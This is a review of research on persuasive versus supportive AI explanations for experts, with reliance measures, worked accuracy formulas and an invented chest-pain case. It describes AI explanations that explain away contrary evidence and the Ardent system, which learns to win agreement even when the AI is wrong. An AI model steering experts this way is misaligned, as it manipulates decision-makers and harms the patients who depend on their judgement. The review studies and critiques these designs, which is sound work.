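# Supportive and persuasive AI explanations for domain experts

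## How an explanation enters a decision, and how reliance is measured

AI decision support is software that proposes an answer, called a recommendation, to a person who makes the final decision. For example, it may suggest a diagnosis to a radiologist reading a scan, or an airport to a pilot in an emergency. These users are domain experts, meaning they have training and experience in the task the AI advises on. Many systems add an explanation of how they arrived at the recommendation.

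A persuasive explanation is meant to make the user accept the AI's answer, usually by giving only the reasons for it. A supportive explanation is meant to help the user reason about the case, whichever answer they reach. Most of the evidence on how experts respond to either kind comes from medicine. No study seems to have asked experts to choose directly between the two under these names, so any claim about which they prefer is inferred from several kinds of study. The effect on decisions is easier to observe, but researchers measure it in ways that can lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanation, so the measures need to be explained first.

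### One decision, step by step

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied how 94 diagnostic radiographers, the professionals who take X-ray images, made decisions with AI advice. Forty were qualified and the rest were students. Each received three cases drawn at random from 21 X-ray examinations of the arm and hand. For each case, the radiographer made a first judgement, from the images alone, about whether they showed a pathology such as a fracture. The radiographer then saw an explanation, a heat map over the X-ray marking the areas that had counted most in the AI's output, and could change the answer. Next, the radiographer saw the AI's recommendation of pathology or no pathology, with its confidence as a percentage, and gave a final decision. The researchers checked this decision against the consensus of three to five earlier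 reports on the same images.

The AI had done well on its laboratory test images but got only 12 of the 21 clinical cases right. Its feedback improved the participants' accuracy except when the AI was wrong or when students were judging X-rays that showed a pathology.

The explanation can also follow the recommendation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave visual puzzles to 27 master's students. The students answered 37.0% correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, so the explanation did not improve accuracy beyond the recommendation alone.

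The first judgement, made before seeing any advice, is the step that real workplaces most often skip. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 asked for one, because otherwise a researcher can't tell whether the advice changed anything. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out two drawbacks. People may cling to an answer they have just given, and in many jobs the case and the advice arrive together, with no separate moment for an unaided decision. Also, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so the numerical results may not carry over to experts, though the measures do well enough.

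### The common forms of explanation

Feature weights are numbers that show how far each fact used in a prediction, such as a patient's age or blood pressure in a risk score, pushed the result up or down. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for computing them.

Heat maps do something similar for images by colouring the regions that mattered most. To make one kind of map, Cohen and colleagues blacked out a small square of the image, recorded how much the AI's score for its chosen answer changed, moved the square along by half its width, and repeated this across the whole image.

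An example-based explanation shows the user a similar past case that got either the same prediction as the present one or the opposite prediction.

Written rationales explain the answer in ordinary sentences. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now usually writes them.

An explanation in any of these forms may add no information to what is in the case. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an ideal reasoner who has the case and the AI's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two things. If explanations help, it is because real people do not extract all the information in the case. The ideal reasoner in the proof also knows how often every pattern goes with every outcome, which no radiologist does, so a well-chosen past case could still teach a radiologist something. But the result does mean that an explanation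 meant to aid a decision should be judged by whether it improves human decisions.

### Sorting the outcomes

The two basic errors are over-reliance, or following wrong advice, and under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice. The success rate that corresponds to over-reliance is error recovery, the share of cases with wrong AI advice where the person still ends with the right answer. The one for under-reliance is agreement with correct advice, the share of cases with correct AI advice where the person ends with the AI's answer.

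In an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestions were correct, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, the figures were 19.8% and 45.5%. Experience helped almost only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms.

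These two rates can't separate influence from coincidence, a weakness that matters most for experts. A specialist who would get 90% of cases right alone will agree with about 90% of correct advice without reading it. Measuring influence therefore requires knowing the specialist's first judgement. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) uses a table of "consultations" to sort cases by whether the advice corrected or spoiled that judgement. The original table uses ones and zeros, which are replaced here with "fracture" and "no fracture" respectively.

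| Right answer | First judgement | AI's recommendation | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | Fracture | No fracture | No fracture | Negative consultation |
| No fracture | No fracture | Fracture | Fracture | Negative consultation |
| Fracture | No fracture | Fracture | Fracture | Positive consultation |
| No fracture | Fracture | No fracture | No fracture | Positive consultation |
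| All other combinations | | | | No consultation |

Their own experiment was on used-car prices, with an AI that was right half the time. Over twelve tasks, participants averaged 0.60 positive and 0.995 negative consultations, so the advice did more harm than good.

The bottom row of the table includes both experts who rejected bad advice and experts who rejected good advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls these outcomes correct and incorrect self-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong.

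Some studies report cruder figures, which measure shifts towards the AI's answer without distinguishing good shifts from bad ones. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer, right or wrong. For numerical estimates, studies can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift towards the AI's figure. A doctor who first estimates a tumour at 10 mm, hears 20 mm from the AI and settles on 15 mm has a weight of advice of one half.

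All the measures that depend on switching miss the case in which the expert begins wrong and the AI makes the same mistake. The expert doesn't switch, so the case counts as no consultation. Raees and Papangelis set out all eight combinations of right and wrong for first judgement, advice and final decision, and this is one that the rival schemes classify differently. The older approach, which uses only the advice and the final decision, counts it as over-reliance. The two ratios exclude it, which is a serious omission for an AI that tends to echo its user.

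Researchers also disagree about what over-reliance means. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to scoring it case by case. They noticed a contradiction in published results. Teams of a person and an AI often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the person should have followed the AI more. Yet most of the errors came from accepting wrong advice, which is usually defined as over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own, and over-reliance as a probability above that of an ideally rational decision-maker. This lets them separate the performance lost by relying too much or too little from the performance lost by failing to tell good advice from bad. For example, if the ideal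 rate is 60%, a doctor who sides with the AI in a random 60% of disagreements relies on it the right amount, but still loses a good deal of performance by following the wrong advice and rejecting the right advice.

Confidence needs a separate measure. Confidence calibration is how well a person's confidence matches how often that person is right. A well-calibrated doctor who is 80% sure of each of a hundred diagnoses gets about eighty of them right. Cohen and colleagues asked the students to rate their confidence on a five-point scale at each stage. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 after they saw the explanation, even though the explanation did not change their accuracy.

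### From reliance to accuracy

Agreement with correct advice and error recovery together determine how often the final decision is right. In a task with two options, let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *a* agreement with correct advice and *r* error recovery. The AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and there the person is right by agreeing. It is wrong in the remaining 1 − *p*, and there the person is right by overriding it. So:

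accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

With more than two options, the sum still works as long as *r* counts only the cases in which the person finds the right answer, because replacing one wrong answer with another does not help.

Suppose adding an explanation raises *a* from 0.70 to 0.85 and lowers *r* from 0.50 to 0.25. People then accept more of the AI's good advice but catch fewer of its mistakes.

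| | *a* | *r* | Accuracy if *p* = 0.80 | Accuracy if *p* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 0.70 | 0.50 | 66% | 62% |
| With the explanation | 0.85 | 0.25 | 73% | 61% |

With the better AI, accuracy rises from 0.56 + 0.10 to 0.68 + 0.05, a gain of seven points. With the weaker one, it falls from 0.42 + 0.20 to 0.51 + 0.10, a loss of one point. The gain, 0.15 × *p*, equals the loss, 0.25 × (1 − *p*), at *p* = 0.625. The explanation and people's response to it are the same in both columns. Whether more agreement improves accuracy therefore depends on how good the AI is and on how much error recovery people give up for it.

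Real data show the same trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car asking prices were reasonable, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Written explanations raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Error recovery went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy rose by about three points because participants followed more of the advice. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that participants had become better at telling good advice from bad. Accepting every recommendation would have given 75% accuracy, while the best of the four groups reached 66.9%.

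In a second puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which of two displays gives higher accuracy depends on *p*. The AI was right 60% of the time. Students who saw written rationales had 84.2% agreement and 16.2% recovery, while students who saw the AI's probability for each option had 75.8% and 37.5%. The formula gives 57.0% accuracy for the rationales and 60.5% for the probabilities, but with an AI that was right more than roughly 72% of the time, the same rates would put the rationales ahead. The groups had only 20 students each and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence about which display is better. On logic questions, the same team found that written rationales raised agreement from 62.5% to 89.2% and recovery from 27.5% to 47.5% compared with the bare answer, and an increase in both rates raises accuracy whatever *p* is.

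It is impossible to tell from accuracy alone which of these things has happened. Schoeffer and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow half its advice at random, which makes them 50% accurate. With one explanation, they catch every AI error but accept only three in seven of its correct answers. With another, they accept six in seven of its correct answers but catch no errors. Both explanations raise accuracy to 60%.

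The break-even figures assume that *a* and *r* stay fixed, but both are habits that can change. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to over-rely on a highly skilled AI and under-rely on a less skilled one. A hospital that tests an explanation with one AI and then uses it with another should expect both rates to change along with *p*.

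## What makes an explanation supportive or persuasive

Persuasive and supportive explanations differ mainly in the question they answer. A persuasive explanation answers why the AI is right, while a supportive one answers what bears on the expert's own hypothesis. The same form of explanation can serve either purpose. For example, a heat map can show why the AI concluded there is a fracture, or it can show the evidence for and against a fracture the radiologist already suspects.

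*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) illustrates the contrast between persuasive and supportive explanations with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you plan to do and offers evidence for and against that plan and any alternative you raise, but never gives you an answer.

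### One case explained both ways

In an invented case, a 61-year-old man comes to hospital after two days of breathlessness and sharp chest pain when he breathes in. He had a knee replacement three weeks ago. His pulse is 112, his oxygen saturation is 91% and his temperature is 38.4 °C. He is coughing up yellow phlegm, and an X-ray shows a small patch of shadowing in the right lung. The doctor suspects pneumonia. The AI's top diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

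A persuasive explanation might read:

> The diagnosis is pulmonary embolism. Knee surgery three weeks ago put this patient at high risk of a clot, and the sharp chest pain, breathlessness, fast pulse (112) and low oxygen (91%) are classic signs of an embolism, which can also raise the temperature to 38.4 °C. The patch on the X-ray is probably lung tissue damaged by the clot, and the yellow phlegm could come from a simple cold. A CT scan of the lung arteries will confirm the diagnosis.

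A supportive explanation might read:

> The temperature of 38.4 °C, the yellow phlegm and the patch on the X-ray support the diagnosis you entered, pneumonia. The sharp chest pain, breathlessness, fast pulse (112) and low oxygen (91%) fit pneumonia and pulmonary embolism equally well, and knee surgery three weeks ago makes an embolism more likely. An embolism could also explain the fever and the patch, though not the phlegm. A CT scan of the lung arteries would show whether there is a clot. You can select another diagnosis to see the evidence for and against it.

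Both texts contain the same findings, but the persuasive one explains away the three that favour pneumonia. A more aggressive version could leave them out. If the man has pneumonia, a doctor who reads the persuasive text has to rebuild the case for it without help. The supportive text still gives the doctor a good reason to look for an embolism if the man has one.

### Where the styles differ

| | Persuasive | Supportive |
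|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Why is the AI right? | What bears on my hypothesis? |
| Evidence | Reasons for the AI's answer, with contrary findings missing or explained away | Reasons for and against each plausible answer |
| Recommendation | Comes first | Comes after the expert's own judgement, or not at all |
| Tone | Certain, however unsure the AI is | As certain as the evidence allows |
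| Other options | The expert can only accept or reject the AI's answer | The expert can ask about any option |

Real systems often mix the two columns. Contrastive explanations, which give reasons for choosing one answer over a particular alternative, are hard to classify. Miller calls them persuasive, although they look two-sided, because the AI's recommendation is one side of every comparison. The doctor could learn why the AI ranks embolism above pneumonia, but not what evidence supports pneumonia or how pneumonia compares with heart failure.

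Even so, a contrastive explanation can improve the user's own reasoning. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the answer a person would probably have given. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' ability to decide without the AI more than "unilateral" explanations, which only justify the AI's choice. The contrastive explanations did not reduce accuracy.

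A two-sided display can also consist of two persuasive texts. Fregosi's *How to Explain in XAI?* criticises "Oracular" systems, which present a single recommendation intended to persuade, and proposes a "Judicial" design that argues for two rival diagnoses side by side. The arguments are deliberately persuasive and need not be factual. The design is supportive in that the doctor has to choose, but two equally polished arguments can make an unlikely diagnosis look as likely as its rival.

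The timing of the recommendation doesn't determine whether an explanation is supportive or persuasive either. Some systems make users commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but Miller still counts these as Bluster because they only delay the recommendation. Conversely, a system can give its own conclusion and still be fairly supportive. *CHORAL* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents interpret a patient's health data. The system shows clinicians a final assessment but keeps the agents' disagreements visible. One clinician said that with a single-agent version, anyone who disagreed with the final judgement still had to work out which part of the reasoning they disagreed with.

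"Persuasive" also has an older meaning that is independent of this one. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguished descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the AI model as possible, from persuasive ones, which give up some fidelity to suit the user. Cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 so that a person can follow it counts as persuasive in this sense. But a simplified explanation can still be balanced about the patient, and a perfectly faithful account of why the model chose embolism would be one-sided.

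### Three meanings of "supporting"

The word "supporting" causes more confusion because papers use it for explanations that support the user's reasoning, the user's conclusion or the AI's prediction. Only the first kind is supportive as defined here.

Supporting a user's conclusion is easy to mistake for supporting their reasoning, since both start from what the user thinks. A confirming explanation backs the conclusion the user already holds, whether or not that conclusion is right. In the invented case, an explanation that listed only the fever, the phlegm and the X-ray patch would be confirming, because it would back the doctor's diagnosis but leave out the recent surgery. Such explanations can be pleasant to receive, and a participant in *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) said of an AI's explanations, "It reassured me that the AI's thinking aligns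 with mine." Herman saw how developers could drift towards confirming explanations, because people trust models that match their expectations, and choosing explanations by user ratings can therefore reward those that match users' mistaken ideas.

The third meaning is common in technical papers. *Explanation Ontology* (2020), a classification of explanation types, describes explanations based on similar past cases as giving "compelling support for the system's conclusions". Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested "supporting explanations" on doctors making diagnoses. Each gave a three- or four-sentence argument for the AI's prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct, so it counts as persuasive in this report. They also tested "counter-explanations", which gave one or two reasons why the prediction might be wrong. A reader who relied only on the labels would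 mistake their results for persuasive explanations for evidence about supportive ones.

### Persuasion as an aim and as an effect

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, use a standard definition of persuasion as influence that is intentional, free of coercion and carried out mainly through language. Some designers state openly that they aim to persuade. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), for example, uses explanations to steer people towards greener options.

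An explanation can influence people even when it isn't written to persuade them. Marusich and colleagues gave 320 online participants AI predictions about whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned above a certain amount. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. Participants followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive explanation seemed to have less effect than the neutral one.

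However, the neutral explanations were neutral only in tone. The language model was instructed to give a prediction and then explain why it had made it, which encourages it to give reasons only for that prediction. This one-sided content may be what persuaded people, but there was no two-sided version to compare it with.

An explanation can persuade even when it draws on arguments from both sides. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding*, Feustel, Schindler and colleagues built a chatbot that offered background knowledge, such as why savings matter in a loan application, from a store of supporting and opposing arguments. They tested it on 80 members of the public, some of whom were given an AI trained to give wrong answers. They expected the background knowledge to expose that AI's inconsistencies and so lower agreement with it. But overall, background knowledge raised agreement with the AI's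 decisions, by an amount that varied between topics. The researchers warn that well-structured arguments may lead people to accept flawed decisions uncritically.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded by a chatbot when they knew it was meant to persuade them. Disclosing this aim was estimated to reduce persuasion on all 60 policy issues. Doctors may react differently to clinical advice than the public does to political arguments. But if they react the same way, persuasive explanations will be less effective in hospitals that are open about using them.

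### The critique of "recommend and defend"

Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, criticises the persuasive style, calling it "recommend and defend". The user poses a problem, and the AI gives a recommendation with an explanation to justify it. Koon draws this critique from Miller, who mainly calls the approach "recommendation-driven" decision support.

Part of the objection is that the explanation covers how the AI reached its decision, while the doctor needs help reaching one. As Miller describes it, a doctor making a diagnosis is trying to explain the patient's symptoms, and the candidate explanations are diseases. An ordinary AI explanation accounts for the AI's output instead, so the doctor has to work out why the software produced that output as well as what is wrong with the patient.

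Koon also objects that users lose control, because the AI has already reached a conclusion and they can only react to it. Koon wants tools to be "pre-conclusive", meaning that they help the user before any conclusion is reached and leave the conclusion to the user. They should also be directable, so that the user decides where and when the AI contributes, and exploratory, so that the user can try out ideas. For example, a doctor might assert a diagnosis and have the AI argue against it. Evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation, is one such design.

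The last objection is that "recommend and defend" can produce both over-reliance and under-reliance. Koon's paper is conceptual and doesn't test this experimentally. The claim about under-reliance is also a problem for the critique, because a more persuasive explanation is an obvious remedy for under-reliance. Written explanations did reduce under-reliance in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

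A study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites is better evidence for the critique. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. A persuasive explanation leaves out or plays down that evidence. The finding also suggests that a good supportive explanation has to challenge the expert's hypothesis, not just list the options neutrally.

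In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) list the extra mental work as a weakness of evaluative AI and consider the approach less suited to fast, low-stakes decisions. Miller likewise accepts that Bluster can be useful when the stakes are low or time is short.

### The case for persuading the expert

In *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations*, Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) argue for the opposing view. They sort decisions by who is right and say what a system should do in each case.

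| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert right** | Nothing more, as both agree on the right answer | Encourage the expert to ignore the AI |
| **Expert wrong** | Persuade the expert to follow the AI | Little it can do, as neither has the right answer |

The argument for persuasion is based on the bottom left cell. If the man in the invented case has an embolism, even a balanced explanation has failed him if it leaves the doctor believing that he has pneumonia.

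Srinivasan and Thomason's results suggest that this failure is common. They looked at cases in which a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Doctors with low trust in the AI rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, and the others rejected 40%. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, and the others accepted 8%. The AI was simulated and had an accuracy of 71%, close to the doctors' 74% on their own.

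Chan and colleagues built Ardent, a system that uses explanations to persuade people to accept an AI's answer. The person states an intended answer, sees the AI's, and then views explanations one at a time for as long as they want. Ardent learns from the final answers alone which kinds of explanation persuade that person, and it shows those first. Its objective is to maximise how often the person ends with the AI's answer, including when the AI is wrong.

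Chan and colleagues rely on the explanations to limit the damage. Ardent can only choose among established methods, such as heat maps and similar images, and can't write arguments. These methods are supposed to make a nonsensical prediction look nonsensical.

This seemed to work in a test where 32 volunteers identified the objects in 70 low-resolution photographs, chosen to be hard, with an AI that was right exactly half the time. Their first answers were 72.5% correct. Final accuracy was 76.1% with explanations in random order and 83.4% with Ardent. Although Ardent was designed to win agreement, it did not lead people to accept most of the AI's errors. Even if the Ardent group accepted every correct answer from the AI, they must have got about two thirds of the images right where the AI was wrong.

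This probably would not carry over to the doctor with the breathless patient. The volunteers could check the AI's answer by looking at the photograph again, but the doctor cannot tell by rereading whether there is a clot. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that most kinds do not. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of visual explanations, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Written rationales are probably worse, because a language model can generate an argument for any answer. For Srinivasan and Thomason's study, a model wrote a supporting explanation for every possible answer to every question.

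Chan and colleagues also simulated clinicians, but the simulation assumed that the effective explanation could never mislead them. No explanation could persuade the clinicians in the cases they handled well, and in the other cases the effective explanation pushed them only towards the right treatment.

### Whether the system can know who is right

The obvious objection to persuasion is that it requires the system to identify which cell of the table applies, which Chan and colleagues themselves call "a very challenging task". When the expert and the AI disagree, the table lists opposite actions depending on who is right, and persuading an expert who is right to change their mind does harm.

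The strength of this argument depends on how accurate the AI and the expert are. When they disagree on a task with two options, exactly one of them is right. If they are equally accurate overall, each is right in half of the disagreements, so always persuading the expert to accept the AI's answer doesn't improve accuracy.

Now suppose the AI is right in 95% of cases and the expert in 80%, and that their errors are independent. Only the AI is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases, and only the expert in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%, so the AI is right in 83% of disagreements. (If their errors are not independent, this figure changes but can't fall below 80%.) An explanation that always persuaded the expert would raise the expert's accuracy from 80% to 95%. A supportive explanation could in principle raise it to 99%, by correcting the expert's errors in the 19% without changing the expert's mind in the 4%.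 But to beat 95%, it would have to change the expert's mind in more than 79% of the cases where only the AI is right, even if it never led the expert to abandon a correct answer. The reply is therefore much weaker when the AI is this much better than the expert.

If an AI is 95% accurate and always persuades the expert, the expert is exactly as accurate as the AI alone. The hospital could then get the same accuracy without explanations by following every recommendation. Persuasion makes sense mainly if a human has to sign off for legal or ethical reasons, and then the signature means rather little. The AI also has to be 95% accurate in the hospital where doctors use it. The AI in the radiographer study by Rainey and colleagues did much worse on clinical cases than on the study's laboratory images.

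A system may instead estimate its uncertainty about each case. Suppose the AI is 90% confident of an embolism and its confidence is well calibrated. That isn't enough to find the right cell, because the doctor may have good reasons to disagree. Suppose the doctor is 80% sure of pneumonia, is equally well calibrated and is relying on separate evidence. If these are the only two possibilities and were equally likely initially, the combined odds are 9:4 in favour of embolism, or 69%. If the AI is only 60% confident, the chance of an embolism falls to 27%. Good confidence estimates can therefore help a system avoid some bad attempts at persuasion, but it also needs information about how sure the expert is and why.

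If the confidence figure is reliable, the system can also show it to the expert directly. Fregosi reports that well-calibrated confidence scores significantly improved the accuracy of people's decisions, while miscalibrated ones led people to follow flawed advice or disregard good advice. Persuasive text can undo this benefit. Marusich and colleagues note that a language model can make an explanation more or less persuasive regardless of the model's confidence, so the phrase "classic signs" could accompany a 60% prediction as easily as a 95% one.

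Finally, an explanation does not have to be one-sided just because a mistaken expert should change their mind. Admitting the evidence against a recommendation might even make it more convincing. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) cites research showing that disclosing unfavourable information can change a source's credibility and persuasiveness, depending on how the message is structured. Justifying one-sided explanations would therefore require evidence that balanced ones lead fewer mistaken experts to change their minds, which Chan and colleagues did not test.

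## How persuasive explanations raise agreement with the AI

An explanation can make users agree with the AI more often by giving them good reasons. It can also do so by improving their opinion of the system, so that they stop checking its answers. The experiments in this area used students and members of the public rather than domain experts, so they can show how explanations persuade people but not how much the same explanations would persuade a doctor.

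### From explanation to less checking

Matschak, Nastjuk and their co-authors, whose used-car experiment supplied the table of consultations, propose a chain of effects. Suppose an AI values a used car at more than $15,000 and lists the brand, age and mileage as its reasons. These reasons seem to show how the AI reached its answer, so the buyer sees it as transparent. They also seem to be the right things to consider, so the buyer concludes that the AI is competent. The buyer also begins to see the AI as making the decision, and so as partly responsible for the outcome. People think harder about decisions they expect to justify, so a buyer who shares the responsibility has less reason to check the AI's answer. All of this can happen even if the reasons are poor ones for this particular car.

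A fluent rationale could start the same chain, perhaps more easily than a list of feature weights, because anyone can follow it.

Transparency can also lower agreement with the AI. If the explanation shows that the AI valued the car by its brand and gave almost no weight to its 200,000 miles, the buyer has a reason to reject the answer. An explanation could therefore raise or lower the number of wrong answers people accept.

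Matschak and colleagues tested both possibilities on 200 online participants, who judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. The task needed no special knowledge. About half the participants saw only the AI's answer, and the rest also saw feature weights computed with SHAP. The AI was originally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered its input data until it was wrong half the time. Afterward, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

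The table gives the estimated strength of each link, in standard deviations. For example, participants who were one standard deviation higher on perceived transparency were about 0.8 standard deviations higher on trust. In a negative consultation, a participant switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

| Link | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Explanation → perceived transparency | 0.192 |
| Perceived transparency → trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 |
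| Perceived transparency → responsibility given to the AI | 0.664 |
| Trust → negative consultations | 0.265 |
| Responsibility → negative consultations | 0.327 |
| Perceived transparency → negative consultations, directly | −0.255 |

Each route's contribution is the product of the coefficients along it. The route through trust adds 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 to negative consultations, and the route through responsibility adds 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217. The direct effect subtracts 0.255, leaving a net increase of 0.173. So participants who found the AI more transparent adopted more of its wrong advice overall. They also corrected more of their own mistakes by following the AI, by almost the same amount (0.174), but none of the separate routes to that benefit was statistically significant.

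### What the car-price experiment can't prove

Splitting a relationship into routes like this is called mediation analysis, and it assumes that the researchers have the direction of cause and effect right. The experiment randomised only the explanation. Participants rated the AI after finishing the tasks, so those who had often switched to its answer may have called it competent to justify switching. Or more trusting people may both rate the AI highly on everything and follow it more. The researchers also tried a model in which trust and responsibility influence each other, and it fitted the data almost as well as their own.

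The protective direct effect is especially fragile. Perceived transparency and negative consultations are positively correlated (0.139). The relationship becomes negative only when the analysis controls for trust and responsibility, which are both closely related to perceived transparency. Even then, it is barely significant (p = .045).

Comparing the randomised groups avoids these problems but gives much weaker support for the chain. Seeing the explanation correlated at 0.230 with perceived transparency, but only at 0.097 with trust, 0.100 with responsibility and 0.105 with negative consultations. In a sample of 200, chance can easily produce a correlation below about 0.14. The experiment therefore shows that explanations made the AI seem more transparent, but it does not establish the later links, which are still plausible.

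A stronger test would also manipulate the later links, for instance by telling half the users that they will have to defend their decisions. Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs, but they did not test this. The responsibility link is the one most likely to differ for experts, because a doctor who may have to answer for a patient's death has more reason to check the AI's advice than someone classifying car prices online.

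### More persuasive wording

If persuasion drives agreement with the AI, more persuasive wording should increase it. Marusich and colleagues predicted this, and also predicted that accuracy would fall. They then compared an AI prediction alone with neutral, mildly persuasive and extremely persuasive rationales. After some practice, each of the 320 participants made 20 judgements and learned after each one whether it was right.

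One neutral rationale supported the prediction that a manager had a high income, despite her 28-hour week, by citing bonuses and stock options. For the extreme version, the researchers asked the language model to write in a style of propaganda and logical fallacies, and it described the same manager as wielding her degree "like a sword of triumph".

Neither prediction held up. The neutral rationales raised reliance significantly, the mildly persuasive ones came close to a significant increase, and the extreme ones seemed to have less effect. Accuracy and confidence calibration did not differ significantly between the four displays.

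The result for the extreme rationales is hard to interpret because they were exaggerated as well as persuasive, and participants may have found them ridiculous. A confident, well-written argument without the exaggeration might persuade more people than the neutral text did, and this experiment can't rule that out.

Marusich and colleagues then looked at why more reliance had not improved accuracy, given that the AI was right roughly 70% of the time. With the bare prediction, participants followed the AI noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding rationales increased how often they followed wrong predictions by at least as much as it increased how often they followed right ones. If both rates rise by five points, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. If the rate for wrong predictions rises more, the gain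 is smaller. One possible reason is that participants already followed most of the correct predictions, which left less room for an increase there.

The extreme rationales also slowed people down, even though response time was measured only after the text had finished appearing. The extra time didn't make them more accurate. Fewer participants beat the AI's accuracy with the two persuasive versions (22.5% and 23.8%) than with the neutral rationale or the bare prediction (31.2% and 30.0%), but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers had not planned the analyses of response time and of right and wrong predictions in advance, so these findings need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

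### A few seconds per explanation

All this assumes that people read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) also assumed this in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* until they looked at their data. Their 283 online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. None reported a job that made them an expert in student support. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then chose again. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases.

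In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on this second step. One explanation also contained a hidden instruction to pick the plainly wrong option, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed the instruction. That figure probably exaggerates the inattention, because the instruction was in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. Across all cases, participants spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own choice.

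People seem to treat sources much the same way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that links to evidence have reduced over-reliance in some studies, even though few users inspect the evidence.

Spillner and colleagues presented the weight of each fact about the student as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a written text. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the bar chart multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 4.9 compared with no explanation, and the text by about 6.5. Highlighting had no clear effect. The text also held participants' attention longest, about four times as long as a suggestion with no explanation.

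Participants who read more did not necessarily check better. The table shows how often participants who saw the written text switched from their first choice to the AI's.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

The text led people new to AI to abandon a right answer almost as often as a wrong one. People with AI experience were better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones, but they also rejected about half of the AI's correct suggestions. These differences were not tested statistically. Experience with AI is also not the same as expertise in the task. A senior surgeon may never have used a chatbot, and this experiment doesn't show which group that surgeon would resemble.

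A format can thus change how often people follow the AI without improving their decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the results of 27 articles on tasks with right and wrong answers. Compared with AI advice alone, adding an explanation improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, so the average person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of people without one. This average may overstate the benefit, since the gain was 0.28 in the studies with the most serious methodological weaknesses and 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, in the soundest ones.

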